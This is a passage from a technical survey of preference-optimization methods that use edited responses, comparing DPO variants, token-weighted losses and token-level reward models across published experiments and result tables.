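Plain DPO lowered F1 for four of six models on the main labels in a task about clinical messages. F1 combines how many of the correct labels a model finds with how many of its labels are right. DPO-Positive beat plain DPO on all six models, but by at most 1.5 points, and four still ended below their starting point. Four also ended below their starting point with TI-DPO, which gives more weight to tokens that strongly affect the output. TI-DPO beat plain DPO by up to 4.2 points on this task, but it did worse than plain DPO on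 four of the six models in a task about relations between terms in scientific papers.

Fodeh and colleagues' own method raises the probability of any token in the correct record whose probability is still low. It improved all six models on the clinical labels, by 4.5 points on average. Some of this gain may come from further training on correct answers. Still, the result suggests that lightly edited pairs need something to keep the probability of the correction from falling, which weights alone don't do.

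Displacement may also be less evenly spread than the theory of shared endings implies. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of it to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. A mask would help with these only if they were unchanged tokens.

Dutulescu and colleagues weight the penalty on each rejected token by how it would affect the preferred response. They compare the token's gradient with the gradient of the preferred response and with the average gradient of all preferred responses. A token whose gradient points the same way gets a smaller penalty. Their formula keeps all weights between about 0.27 and 0.73, so every rejected token is still penalized.

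A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model trained with this objective on about 209,000 ordinary preference pairs averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks, against 41.02 for plain DPO. Random weights and uniform weights with the same mean did worse, so a weaker penalty does not explain the whole gain. The gain was uneven, and the score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 33.26 to 29.76.

The same comparison included AAO, which reduces the weight of tokens that closely match a token in the other response. It averaged 40.52, below plain DPO. Dutulescu and colleagues attribute this to AAO ignoring context. In their arithmetic example, the wrong number in the rejected response also appears in the preferred one, where it is correct, so AAO treats it as shared. A diff is less prone to this error because it aligns the texts in order, but it can still match a word that has a different role in each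 text.

### Does DPO already learn which tokens matter?

All these weights assume that DPO cannot find the important tokens by itself. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that it can. They treat each token as a separate decision and show that, for the best possible model under a given reward,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

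Here $\pi^*$ is the best model, $r$ is the reward for one token, and $V^*$ is the value of continuing with $\pi^*$, including the cost of moving away from the reference model. The right-hand side is an advantage, so after ideal training, the change in a token's log-probability would equal its credit, even though nobody labelled any tokens.

In the crust example, if $\beta$ is 1 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 at the end, the value before the third element is $\log(0.4e+0.6)\approx0.52$. The credit is about −0.52 for "iron" and 0.48 for "aluminium", so the best model lists iron with probability 0.36 instead of 0.6. After "iron" the reward is 0 whatever follows, so the later "Iron", a knock-on edit, has a credit of exactly 0 and the best model leaves its probability there unchanged. DPO's gradient, however, initially penalizes both words.

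In a demonstration, Rafailov and colleagues used a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. One post described a $38,000 offer for an entry-level job. They changed its summary to say $250,000 and a management position, then coloured each token by its log-ratio. The wrong salary and position stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values.

They call this evidence qualitative and ask for a larger study. Both inserted phrases contradicted the post, so the example doesn't show whether the model would penalize a word that changed only because of an earlier error. The theorem describes the result of ideal training, and its authors note that the data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

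Edited pairs may be poor data for learning how much each token contributes. The loss depends only on the sum of the log-ratios in each response, so a drop of 0.52 on the first "iron" gives the same sum as a drop of 0.26 on each "iron". Telling these cases apart requires pairs in which one word changes without the other. Separately sampled responses will sometimes differ in that way, but an editor who keeps the text consistent will always change both words.

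Measurements of trained models also give reasons for doubt. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) finds that a DPO model differs from its reference mostly in the first tokens of a response. This could be correct credit if early choices determine the response's quality, but it leaves little room to correct errors that appear late. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) finds that when $\beta$ is small, the probabilities of a few vocabulary tokens change drastically, with some tokens becoming about 22,000 times less likely on average. A shift that large across many contexts looks more like a general change in vocabulary than a correction of particular mistakes.

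### Comparing later words after different beginnings

Comparing whole responses also causes a problem for edits late in a text. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization* that DPO computes the probabilities of later segments in the two responses after different beginnings. In the crust example, it compares "Aluminium" after a list containing aluminium with "Iron" after a list containing iron. Both words are sensible continuations, so the comparison does not show which is better in either context.

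Cui and colleagues wanted translated film dialogue to take as long to speak as the original lines. Each response contained 35 lines. For each line, they sampled up to 20 translations given the same preceding text, and applied the DPO loss to the translations that matched the original duration best and worst. They then added the preferred translation to the preceding text for the next line.

For Chinese–English translation with Qwen2.5-14B, this reduced the average duration penalty from 0.423 to 0.272. Plain DPO on whole responses reduced it only to 0.408. With GLM-4-9B, plain DPO made no improvement.

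The different beginnings are probably not the only reason plain DPO failed. It received one comparison for a 35-line response, whereas Cui and colleagues' method could receive one for every line. When they used PPO with a separate reward for each line, which involves no paired comparisons, the penalty fell to 0.315. Much of the improvement may therefore come from more detailed feedback.

Applied to edits, the remedy would place the original and corrected versions of each changed span after the same corrected text. "Iron" in the last sentence would then follow a list containing aluminium, where it is a mistake. The model would already give it a low probability there, so the penalty would be small and would discourage a real error. This would make knock-on edits largely harmless without anyone having to identify them. The remedy would not help with preferential edits, because "fake" and "artificially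 generated" are equally acceptable after the same beginning, and training would still favour the editor's choice.

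## Training experiments that weight the changed tokens in the loss

An edited response gives a training method a better text to imitate, a worse text to avoid, and a list of the differences between them. Supervised fine-tuning on corrections uses only the better text. DPO uses both texts, and weighted losses use the list as well. An experiment can isolate what the list adds only if it keeps the texts the same and changes just the weights. The first experiments, from 2023, often changed several things at once, and they used models that are small by today's standards.

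### Rewarding added words and penalizing removed ones

Guo and colleagues call their method FIGA. They had Alpaca-7B, an early open model, answer questions from five public datasets that also contain reference answers. They kept the questions on which a reward model scored Alpaca's answer low and the reference answer high. They then asked ChatGPT to revise Alpaca's answer with as few edits as possible, using the reference as a guide. This produced 17,333 pairs. The revisions differed from Alpaca's answers by 39 edits on average, compared with 76 for the reference answers.

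With $\hat y$ as the original and $\tilde y$ as the revision, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{added}}\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_t\mid x,\tilde y_{<t})+0.5\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{removed}}\log\pi_\theta(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})$$

A substitution counts as one removed token and one added token. Unchanged tokens have no weight in either text. A filter also restricts the second sum to removed tokens with a negative log-probability below 0.6, or a probability above about 0.55 under the model.

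The table gives the average of seven scores, which cover knowledge, truthfulness, social bias and the quality of open-ended answers.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before this training | 31.7 |
| Full method | 34.9 |
| No penalties | 34.2 |
| Penalties only on removed tokens that fail the filter | 29.3 |
| Penalties on every removed token | 28.1 |
| Weight of 0.3 on unchanged tokens in the revision | 33.0 |
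| Reference answers instead of revisions | 31.1 |

The penalties add 0.7 points to the average score, all from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA accuracy was 42.0% with penalties and 37.0% without, while differences on the other six scores nearly cancel out. TruthfulQA accuracy also varied a lot with the amount of training data. Alpaca started at 33.7%, then scored 26.3% after training on 4,000 pairs and 33.2% after 8,000.

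The row with a weight of 0.3 on unchanged tokens comes closest to a test of the effect of location. It uses the same texts and penalties, and the average falls by 1.9 points. TruthfulQA again accounts for about three quarters of that fall. A weight of 0.3 is also well below the full weight that ordinary fine-tuning would give every token in the revision.

Guo and colleagues also asked ChatGPT which words improved the answer and rewarded only those. Without penalties, this averaged 31.6, compared with 34.2 when they rewarded the words in the diff.

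### Noisy labels or an unstable penalty

Penalizing every removed token left the model 3.6 points below the Alpaca model it started from, a drop far larger than the gain from careful penalties.

Many of the removed tokens may have been fine. The prompt allowed ChatGPT to replace wording in answers that lacked detail with synonymous wording from the reference, and told it to rephrase badly organised answers. Both instructions encourage edits that reflect preference rather than correct errors. When three people checked 20 of the model's answers from before the training, they found a lack of detail in 35% and inaccuracy in 20%. Missing detail can be fixed by adding text, so it is not a reason to penalise any word in the original.

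The penalty itself could also be the cause. It is a log-probability, which has no lower limit, so the loss keeps falling as a removed token's probability approaches zero. DPO's gradient shrinks once the model clearly separates the two responses, but FIGA's loss has no such mechanism. Its gradient for a token of probability $p$ has size $2(1-p)$, so it is largest for tokens that are already unlikely.

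Unlikelihood training uses a different penalty, $-\log(1-p)$. Its gradient has size $2p$, so it shrinks as the token becomes less likely. The table compares the two penalties on the tokens from the earlier examples and on one unlikely word. It omits FIGA's factor of 0.5.

| Removed token | Probability | Log-probability penalty | Unlikelihood penalty | Passes FIGA's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "iron" in the list | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | yes |
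| "Iron" in the last sentence | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1.9 | yes |
| "fake" | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | no |
| an unlikely word | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.1 | no |

The unlikelihood penalty is more stable, but it is largest on knock-on edits, to which the model rightly assigns high probability. FIGA's filter also leaves the knock-on edit penalized. It removes the penalty from the unlikely word and from "fake", the preferential edit, so both explanations predict that the filter will help.

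Judging by the scores, instability is more likely to be the main cause. When every removed token was penalized, accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, fell from 40.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Wrongly penalizing some synonyms should change how a model phrases its answers, but it seems unlikely to erase most of its knowledge.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues report supporting evidence in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, which proposes the BMC method. During DPO training, the first token of a wrong span usually had a low probability, and the tokens after it had higher ones because they continued from it. A filter that keeps only likely tokens will therefore tend to drop the start of an error and penalize the rest. FIGA's filter probably made the labels less accurate about where the errors were, yet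 it raised the average by 6.8 points.

Noisy labels may still have added to the damage. A direct test would be to apply the same penalty to unlikely tokens that the editor kept. If the model collapsed just as badly, label noise could not be the main problem.

FIGA did poorly when Jiang and colleagues ran it as a baseline. On Llama 2 7B, it lowered average accuracy from 59.0% to 55.8% on question answering and from 47.6% to 44.6% on mathematics. They also used AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares responses with those of a reference model. FIGA raised Llama 3 8B's win rate there from 7.5% to 8.4%, while plain DPO reached 16.0%.

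### Edits from clinicians' daily work

*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) used corrections that doctors and scribes had made for their own records, not for research. A small summarization model, T5-small, wrote notes from recordings of medical appointments, and the doctors and scribes corrected them without instructions about how to edit. The training set contained 1,279 short summaries from the notes of seven physicians. The edits changed only 6.17% of the tokens.

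Their method, SALT, raises the probability of every word in the edited summary and of the words in the original that the clinician kept. It applies the unlikelihood penalty to the words the clinician removed. The printed equations differ from this description by also penalizing the words the clinician added, but the researchers presumably ran the method as described.

They measured the results with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a new summary shares with the clinician's version. The table includes 95% confidence intervals.

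| Training | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Edited summary, equal weights | 57.77 ± 0.28 |
| Edited summary, less weight on changed words | 57.70 ± 0.25 |
| Edited summary, more weight on changed words | 57.84 ± 0.36 |
| Original summary only, with penalties | 57.57 ± 0.66 |
| Both summaries (SALT) | 58.39 ± 0.57 |

The first three rows use the same text with different weights, and their scores are almost identical. Weighting the words the clinician added made no measurable difference, although there were few changed tokens for the weights to affect. Including the original summary raised the score by 0.62 points, but the intervals overlap. That gain could come from the penalties or from the extra training on words the clinician kept.

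The penalties did not help a larger model, T5-large. Its ROUGE-1 was 64.28 after training on the edited summaries alone and 63.47 with SALT. The clinicians had edited T5-small's output, so the penalties targeted T5-small's mistakes, some of which T5-large may never have made.

Yao and colleagues also compared SALT with plain DPO on the same pairs, using GPT-2. On a scale from 0 to 1, ROUGE-1 was 0.394 for SALT, 0.381 for fine-tuning on the edited summaries, and 0.379 and 0.372 for DPO with two values of $\beta$. They attribute DPO's weaker result to its penalty on the whole original summary, most of which the clinician had kept. But SALT, unlike DPO, also directly raises the probability of the edited summary. DPO can lower that probability when the edits are light, so this difference alone could explain the gap.

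Compared with fine-tuning on the edited summaries, SALT produced about 7% fewer of the words that clinicians had added, but about 7% more of the medical concepts they had added. If the edits had mainly taught the model the clinicians' stylistic preferences, we would expect the opposite. These figures have no confidence intervals.

Real edits are scarce, so Yao and colleagues also made "imitation edits" by treating reference summaries, which people had written independently, as corrections of the model's summaries. A diff marked 45.59% of the tokens as changed. To make training more stable, they stopped penalizing changed tokens that stood alone, on the grounds that these were often punctuation or plural endings. They also discarded any pair in which more than 60% of the tokens had changed. Together, these rules reduced the changed tokens to 19.07% and removed 21.38% of the data.

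With these labels, adding the original summaries to training raised ROUGE-1 by about half a point on each of three summarization datasets. But the first rule could easily remove the wrong labels. In the answer about the Earth's crust, it would drop the label on "iron" in the opening list, which is the only factual error, and keep most of the labels in the rewritten last sentence. Correcting a wrong dose in a clinical note can also change just one token.

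Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a clinician changed a word because it was wrong or because of personal preference. They recommend separating the two, using error corrections to improve the model for everyone and preferences to personalise it.

### Putting the weights into DPO

Later methods mostly keep DPO's comparison of two responses and change how much each token counts. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao et al., 2023) did this for a model that describes images. In about 1,400 responses, annotators corrected the parts that did not match the image, such as objects that weren't there or wrong counts. Responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Because the annotators' job was to correct hallucinations, fewer of these edits should be matters of taste than in ChatGPT's revisions for FIGA.

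Yu and colleagues replace the log-probability of a response in the DPO loss with a weighted average. If $U$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $C$ the set of changed tokens and $p_t$ the probability of token $t$, then

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t\in U}\log p_t+\gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log p_t\Big],\qquad N=|U|+\gamma\,|C|$$

The experiments set $\gamma$ to 5, so each changed token has five times the weight of an unchanged one. In a response of 80 tokens with 10 changed, this raises the changed tokens' share of the total weight from 12.5% to about 42%.

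In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models that write chest X-ray reports from referring to earlier scans they were never given. Models often do this because radiologists' reports mention earlier scans. GPT-4 edited 19,806 reports by radiologists line by line, rewriting or deleting only the lines that mentioned an earlier exam. The edited report served as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. The researchers then compared weights of 1 (plain DPO), 0.5 and 0 for the unchanged lines.

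Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a therapy assistant not to agree with an autistic child's mistakes or follow the child off the subject. GPT-4.1 wrote a worse version of each response the assistant had got right and a better version of each one it had got wrong. An expert removed unsuitable pairs, leaving 912. In the rejected response, the loss gives changed tokens a weight of 2 and unchanged tokens a weight of 0.5. Tokens in the preferred response keep their ordinary weights.

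The table shows the results of adding each ingredient in turn. Lower is better in the first two rows.

| Measure | Before training on edits | Imitating the corrections | Plain DPO | Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: responses with a hallucination | 65.1% | not tested | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| Banerjee and colleagues: lines per report that mention an earlier exam | 1.34 | 1.28 | 0.42 | 0.28 (weight 0.5), 0.39 (weight 0) |
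| Lai and colleagues: responses without sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 68.1% | 86.8% | 92.3% |

In the two studies that tested all the steps, the biggest improvement came from training the model on the worse text as well as the better one. Weighting the changed tokens made a smaller difference, and in each study there is some doubt about what caused it.

Yu and colleagues tested 146 responses, so their gain of 2 points amounts to three responses. Errors about position appeared in 11 responses instead of 17, but errors about number appeared in 21 instead of 17. The weighted score also divides by $N$, which plain DPO doesn't do, so the comparison changes two things at once. Their stronger result is that training on 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as training on 2,200 ranked pairs from another project, although the two sets also differed in their prompts and annotators.

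In the radiology experiment, ignoring unchanged lines entirely reduced mentions of earlier exams only from 0.42 to 0.39 per report, with overlapping confidence intervals. The small effect is surprising because GPT-4 was looking only for these mentions, and a keyword count suggests that about 98% of the lines it changed contained one. Halving the weight of unchanged lines reduced the mentions more, but in a blind review of 33 cases, radiologists found clinically significant errors in 85% of the half-weight model's reports, compared with 64% of the plain DPO model's.

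The better result at half weight may not come from the weighting. Banerjee and colleagues saved each model at several stages of training and picked the stage with the best balance between accuracy and mentions of earlier exams, so the half-weight model may simply have given up more accuracy for fewer mentions. GPT-4's edits were also incomplete, since about 40% of the training lines that mentioned an earlier exam still did so afterwards, by the same keyword count. GPT-4 left a little under half of these lines unchanged. Their mentions appear in both versions of a report, so no weight on the changed lines can teach the model to avoid them. GPT-4 rewrote the rest without removing every mention, so the preferred responses contain some of the wording that training was meant to suppress.

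### Separating corrected text from its location

Jiang and colleagues' experiment is the most useful for separating the two gains. They began with ordinary preference pairs and had GPT-4 edit each rejected response, using the preferred one as a guide. They then trained on the original pairs and on the edited pairs, with and without weights. The weights multiply each token's log-ratio in the DPO loss:

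$$\lambda_t=\begin{cases}1+\min(1/p_t,\ \delta) & \text{for changed tokens}\\ 1 & \text{for unchanged tokens}\end{cases}$$

The best value of $\delta$ was about 3, which makes a changed token count between two and four times as much as an unchanged one. Arena-Hard is another test in which a judge model compares responses. The scores below are percentages, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores include a correction for length.

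| Test | Original pairs, DPO | Original pairs, weighted | Edited pairs, DPO | Edited pairs, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, Llama 2 7B | 61.3 | 62.5 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics, Llama 2 7B | 48.3 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 49.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | 16.0 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B | 15.1 | 16.4 | 18.6 | 20.8 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B | 17.6 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
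| Arena-Hard, Mistral 7B | 13.6 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 17.6 |

Across the six rows, edited text adds an average of 2.1 points to plain DPO, and weighting the changed tokens adds another 1.5. Part of the first gain depends on the correction for length. With Llama 3 8B, training on edited pairs made responses about a quarter shorter, and the uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 14.8% to 14.4%.

The weights also help on the original pairs, by 1.1 points on average. The two responses in those pairs come from different sources, so a diff between them marks most of the text, including many harmless differences in wording. If the weights worked by emphasizing errors, they should help far more on edited pairs, but the gain on the original pairs is about three quarters as large. Some of the gain may come from stronger updates, since the weights at least double the contribution of every marked token.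 A run with the same weights on randomly chosen tokens would help show whether it does.

Another reason for the small contrast is that the edited pairs were not very similar either. Jiang and colleagues sorted the instruction-following data into six groups by edit distance, where 0 means identical texts. In the four groups with the most similar original pairs, average distances ranged from 0.57 to 0.76 before GPT-4's targeted changes and from 0.45 to 0.61 after them. Lai and colleagues used a prompt that asked for minimal edits, but their training pairs were only 37% similar by edit distance. In both cases the diff marks a large part of the response, whereas the clinicians changed about one token in sixteen.

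Lai and colleagues also tested leaving out the instruction to make minimal edits. Plain DPO then scored 84.1% and weighted DPO 87.9%, so the weights added 3.8 points, compared with 5.5 with the instruction. A smaller gain would be expected if needless edits make the labels less accurate. But the test set has only 182 items, so the gain shrank by just three responses, from ten to seven.

### Which response carries the weights

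Lai and colleagues' gains were larger on the other two models. Weighting raised the score from 78.6% to 88.5% on a Chinese version of Llama 3 8B and from 79.7% to 89.0% on Yi-1.5-9B. A human expert's ratings of the same responses agreed closely with these scores. The models date from 2024 but are the most recent in this group of experiments, and the results look like good evidence for weighting by location.

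Putting weights only on the rejected response complicates that reading. Under plain DPO, the opening words that the two responses share cancel out. If shared tokens in the rejected response count only half, these words enter the loss with a weight of $1-0.5=+0.5$, and training raises their probability. The method therefore implicitly includes some ordinary fine-tuning on text that was already good. If the weights are only on the preferred response, the shared opening gets a weight of $0.5-1=-0.5$, and training lowers its probability.

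Lai and colleagues tested these variants on Qwen2.5-7B, and the results follow the net weight on the shared opening.

| Where the weights apply | Net weight on shared opening | Without sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected response only | +0.5 | 92.3% | 7.8 | 0.33% |
| Both responses | 0 | 90.1% | 11.0 | 1.41% |
| Preferred response only | −0.5 | 80.8% | 17.2 | 5.28% |
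| Neither (plain DPO) | 0 | 86.8% | 17.8 | 4.13% |

The two responses usually share the token that ends them as well. It doesn't cancel exactly because it follows different text in each response, but the same imbalance favours it when the weights apply only to the rejected response. Lai and colleagues found that plain DPO made the model much less likely to stop where the reference response ends, and that their weights nearly restored the earlier probability. This would explain why the responses became shorter and less repetitive.

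The fairest estimate of what location adds in this experiment is therefore the 3.3-point gain (six responses out of 182) from plain DPO to weighting the changed tokens in both responses. The remaining 2.2 points come from the imbalance. Adding a small fine-tuning term on the preferred response could probably achieve much of that without a diff.

### Weights inside a changed span

A diff gives every token in a changed span the same label. BMC's formula includes $1/p_t$, which gives more weight to unlikely tokens, up to the cap $\delta$. This emphasizes the first token of a wrong span, where the error often begins. With $\delta=1$, every changed token has a weight of 2, and accuracy on question answering was lower than with $\delta=3$. This is modest evidence that some changed tokens should get more weight than others.

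BMC therefore emphasizes the tokens that FIGA's filter leaves out. The two results are compatible if unlikely tokens are useful labels but dangerous to penalize without a limit. In BMC, both DPO and the cap on the weights limit the penalty.

The formula handles knock-on edits well and preferential edits badly. "Iron" in the last sentence, with a probability of 0.95, gets a weight of about 2, and multiplying by its gradient size of 0.1 gives a push of only 0.2. The push is about 2.1 for "iron" in the list and 3.0 for "fake", which the editor merely disliked. A model's uncertainty can mean either that it is about to make a mistake or that several wordings would do.

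Uncertainty is also a poor substitute for the diff as a way to identify changed tokens. In Lai and colleagues' data, changed tokens had an average probability of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for shared tokens. But when they used low probability to predict which tokens had changed, the F1 score was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for a random selection of the same size.

The 2026 method of Dutulescu and colleagues computes weights from gradients instead of a diff, and it produces a similar pattern within errors. In one rejected response, the tokens that introduced a fabricated item received large weights, while the tokens that completed its name received small ones. In another, the word "acid" received a small weight where it was correct and a large one where it was wrong. These examples come from a set of three hand-picked responses, so they don't show how often the method weights tokens correctly.

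*PORT* (2026) treats the labels as unreliable and looks for weights that would make training on noisy preference pairs produce the same model as training on clean ones. It recomputes the weights from the data and the current model during training, and treats them as constants when computing the gradient. The formula assigns one weight to each position and applies it to the tokens at that position in both responses. This would cause problems with edited text, because inserting a word near the beginning shifts every later word by one, and each weight after that point would then apply to two words that don't correspond.

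## Training experiments that learn a token-level reward from edits

A diff can label only a response that somebody has edited, so the weighted losses train on a fixed collection of edited pairs. But the language model changes during training and starts to make mistakes that the collection doesn't contain. Sending every new response to an editor would be slow and expensive. Several groups have instead used edits to train a reward model that scores each token of an unedited response. PPO can use those scores to train the language model on its own latest responses.

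Such a reward model in effect predicts what the editor would change. If the editor replaces a phrase in some responses and keeps it in others, the model gives the phrase an intermediate score, so haphazard edits partly average out. But the model also learns the editor's consistent habits, so if the editor always replaces "fake" with "artificially generated", it penalizes "fake" in every new response.

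### From edits to a score for each token

Xu and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons between whole responses. The model outputs a reward $r_t$ for each token, and a response's score is the average of these rewards, $R(y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_t$. They used the usual reward-model loss, $-\log\sigma(R(y_w)-R(y_l))$, where $y_w$ is Claude-2's edited version and $y_l$ is the original.

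To see which tokens this trains, let $U$ be the set of unchanged tokens, and let $C_w$ and $C_l$ be the changed tokens in the two versions. If every unchanged token earns the same reward in both versions, the difference in scores is

$$R(y_w)-R(y_l)=\Big(\frac{1}{T_w}-\frac{1}{T_l}\Big)\sum_{t\in U}r_t+\frac{1}{T_w}\sum_{t\in C_w}r_t-\frac{1}{T_l}\sum_{t\in C_l}r_t$$

If the two versions also have the same length, the first term disappears. Training then raises the rewards of the tokens that Claude-2 added and lowers those of the tokens it removed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge they have no rigorous proof that this way of allocating reward works.

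Neither assumption fits the answer about the Earth's crust very well. The original has 49 words and the correction has 58. A diff keeps 41 of the original's words, and their average reward enters the comparison with a weight of $41\times(1/58-1/49)\approx-0.13$, so training can widen the gap slightly by lowering the rewards of these shared words.

The assumption of equal rewards is exactly true before the first change, because a left-to-right reward model has the same input in both cases. After that the inputs differ. The loss constrains only the two averages, so the reward model could give the low reward to the full stop after "iron" instead of to "iron" itself. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity by adding terms to the training loss that push the score at each point towards the expected final score. The change in score when a token is added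 would then estimate that token's advantage.

Xu and colleagues also count a token as unchanged only if the same token is at the same position in the other version. When Claude-2 inserted "synthetic" near the start of the explanation of adversarial networks, every later word shifted one position, so almost all of them count as changed. This probably does little harm, since a shifted word appears in both sums and its two rewards largely cancel.

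*TLCR* (2024) trains directly on the diff labels. It gives GPT-4 a prompt, a response that people rejected and the one they preferred, with instructions to improve the rejected response with minimal changes. A Levenshtein diff then labels removed tokens as negative, added tokens as positive and the rest as neutral. A discriminator based on Llama 2 7B learns to estimate the probability $D$ that a token is positive, given the prompt and the text so far. The training targets are 1 for positive tokens, 0 for negative and 0.5 for neutral. During PPO, each token receives a reward of $2D-1$, which lies between −1 and 1.

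The discriminator's loss is smallest when $D$ equals the average target for that token in that context. A perfectly trained discriminator would therefore give a reward of

$$r=P(\text{added})-P(\text{removed})$$

where the probabilities describe how often GPT-4 adds or removes the token in such contexts. Suppose GPT-4 replaced "fake" in 30% of similar contexts and kept it in the others. Then $D$ is 0.35 and the graded reward is −0.3, whereas a diff of any single response would give −1 or 0.

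The researchers compared this with a fixed version that rounds each reward to −1 or 1, or to 0 if the discriminator's confidence is below 0.6 in both directions. In the example, the confidence that "fake" is negative is 0.65, so the fixed version penalizes it as heavily as a plain factual error.

Another approach trains a model to make the corrections and uses its probabilities as the reward. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) do this in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, with a method they call RLMEC. They collected wrong solutions from their own model and gave each one to Claude 2 with the question and a reference solution. Claude 2 identified the first wrong step, then corrected the solution. The instructions asked for minimal modifications and included hand-written examples that changed very few tokens. Chen and colleagues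 then fine-tuned a copy of their model on Claude 2's answers to create a rewriter.

To score a new solution, they put it into the rewriter's prompt and compute the probability $p_t$ that the rewriter would write each token again. The rewriter has learned to copy whatever is right, so a low probability suggests an error. The reward is

$$r_t=\begin{cases}\text{clip}(p_t-0.5,\,-0.1,\,0) & \text{if the solution is wrong}\\ \text{clip}(p_t-0.5,\,0,\,0.5) & \text{if the solution is right}\end{cases}$$

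where $\text{clip}(z,a,b)$ moves $z$ to the nearest value between $a$ and $b$. In a wrong solution, a token with a probability of at least 0.5 earns 0, and one with a probability below 0.4 gets the full penalty of −0.1. The penalties are therefore almost all-or-nothing, and the largest is a fifth of the size of the largest reward.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about Natalia, who sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The wrong solution correctly computes 24 for May but halves it again to get 12 for April. In the illustration, two tokens in the April step receive −0.1 and the next two receive 0.

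The rewriter's prompt includes the reference solution, so RLMEC can score a new answer only if somebody has already solved the question. This limits the main advantage of learning a reward.

In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) used ordinary preference pairs, without an editor. They trained a model to output the preferred response whether it was given the rejected response or the preferred one. Each token in a new response gets a reward of +1 until the response first differs from this model's output. After that, a token gets −1 if it differs from what the model would have written at that point, and 0 if it matches.

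One of their examples is a reply that begins "Making bombs is unsafe. If you need". The model would have started the second sentence with "You", so "If" gets a reward of −1, even though many sentences that begin with "If" would have been fine. A rule that penalizes every departure from one model's preferred wording will penalize many acceptable choices like this one.

### Where the blame for a knock-on edit goes

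In the weighted losses, a label on a knock-on edit acts directly on that token. PPO works differently, because it trains on advantages and computes them from the rewards. When each token has its own reward, the advantage is

$$A_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $V$ is now the expected sum of the rewards still to come.

Suppose the reward model gives −1 to "iron" in the list, −1 to "Iron" in the last sentence and 0 to everything else. As before, the language model lists iron with probability 0.6, and its last sentence always matches the list. Before the third element, the expected sum of the remaining rewards is $0.6\times(-2)=-1.2$. Once the model has listed iron, one more penalty is certain, so the expected sum is −1. The advantage of the first "iron" is $-1-1+1.2=-0.8$, and the advantage of the later "Iron" is $-1+0+1=0$.

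PPO has moved the penalty for the knock-on edit back to the word that caused it. The mistake still counts twice, so an error that forces ten later changes is penalized more than one that forces none. The result also depends on the value function learning to predict the later penalty. Otherwise, some of the penalty stays on the second "Iron".

Preferential edits do not benefit in this way. If "fake" has a reward of −0.3 and an equally likely alternative has a reward of 0, the advantage of "fake" is −0.15, and training moves the model towards the alternative. With a learned reward and a good value function, the editor's taste should therefore be a bigger problem than knock-on edits.

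RLMEC multiplies each token's reward directly by the gradient, without a value function, so it depends more on the rewriter. The rewriter computes each token's probability given the original solution's preceding tokens. If those tokens list iron, the rewriter may predict "Iron" next and assign that word no penalty. But its training examples never contain an uncorrected error followed by more text, so it might equally return to the reference solution and penalize the word. Zhou and colleagues' reward also compares later tokens given the response's own beginning, so it is similarly uncertain whether it would penalize a word that follows from an earlier error.

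*Edit-Wise Preference Optimization for Grammatical Error Correction* reports an experiment that suggests the choice of token to blame matters in practice. The researchers took rejected corrections, fixed what they call pivot tokens by hand, and let the model rewrite everything after them. The $F_{0.5}$ score, which weights precision above recall, was 6.7 and 5.2 points higher in the two comparisons than when they fixed only the pivot tokens. The experiment is close to Zhang's definition of credit because it changes a token and lets the model write the rest. Some later mistakes evidently depended on the pivots, so the method gives pivots extra weight.

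### One score or many

Three of the experiments compare token-level rewards with a single score derived from the same corrections. The table also shows PPO with an ordinary reward model trained on preference pairs.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Corrections, one score | Corrections, token-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-2's edits: win rate against Davinci003 | 46.5% | 51.2% | 51.6% |
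| GPT-4's edits: MT-Bench, out of 10 | 4.68 | 4.21 | 4.89 (fixed), 5.04 (graded) |
| Learned corrections: win rate on dialogue summaries, 7B | 54% | 78% | 81% |
| Learned corrections: win rate on safety, 7B | 60% | 64% | 81% |

The first row comes from Xu and colleagues, who trained LLaMA-7B and had Claude compare its answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Each score has a margin of 1.8 points either way. Replacing ordinary preference pairs with edited ones accounts for 4.7 of the 5.1 points gained. The token-level reward adds the other 0.4, well within the margin.
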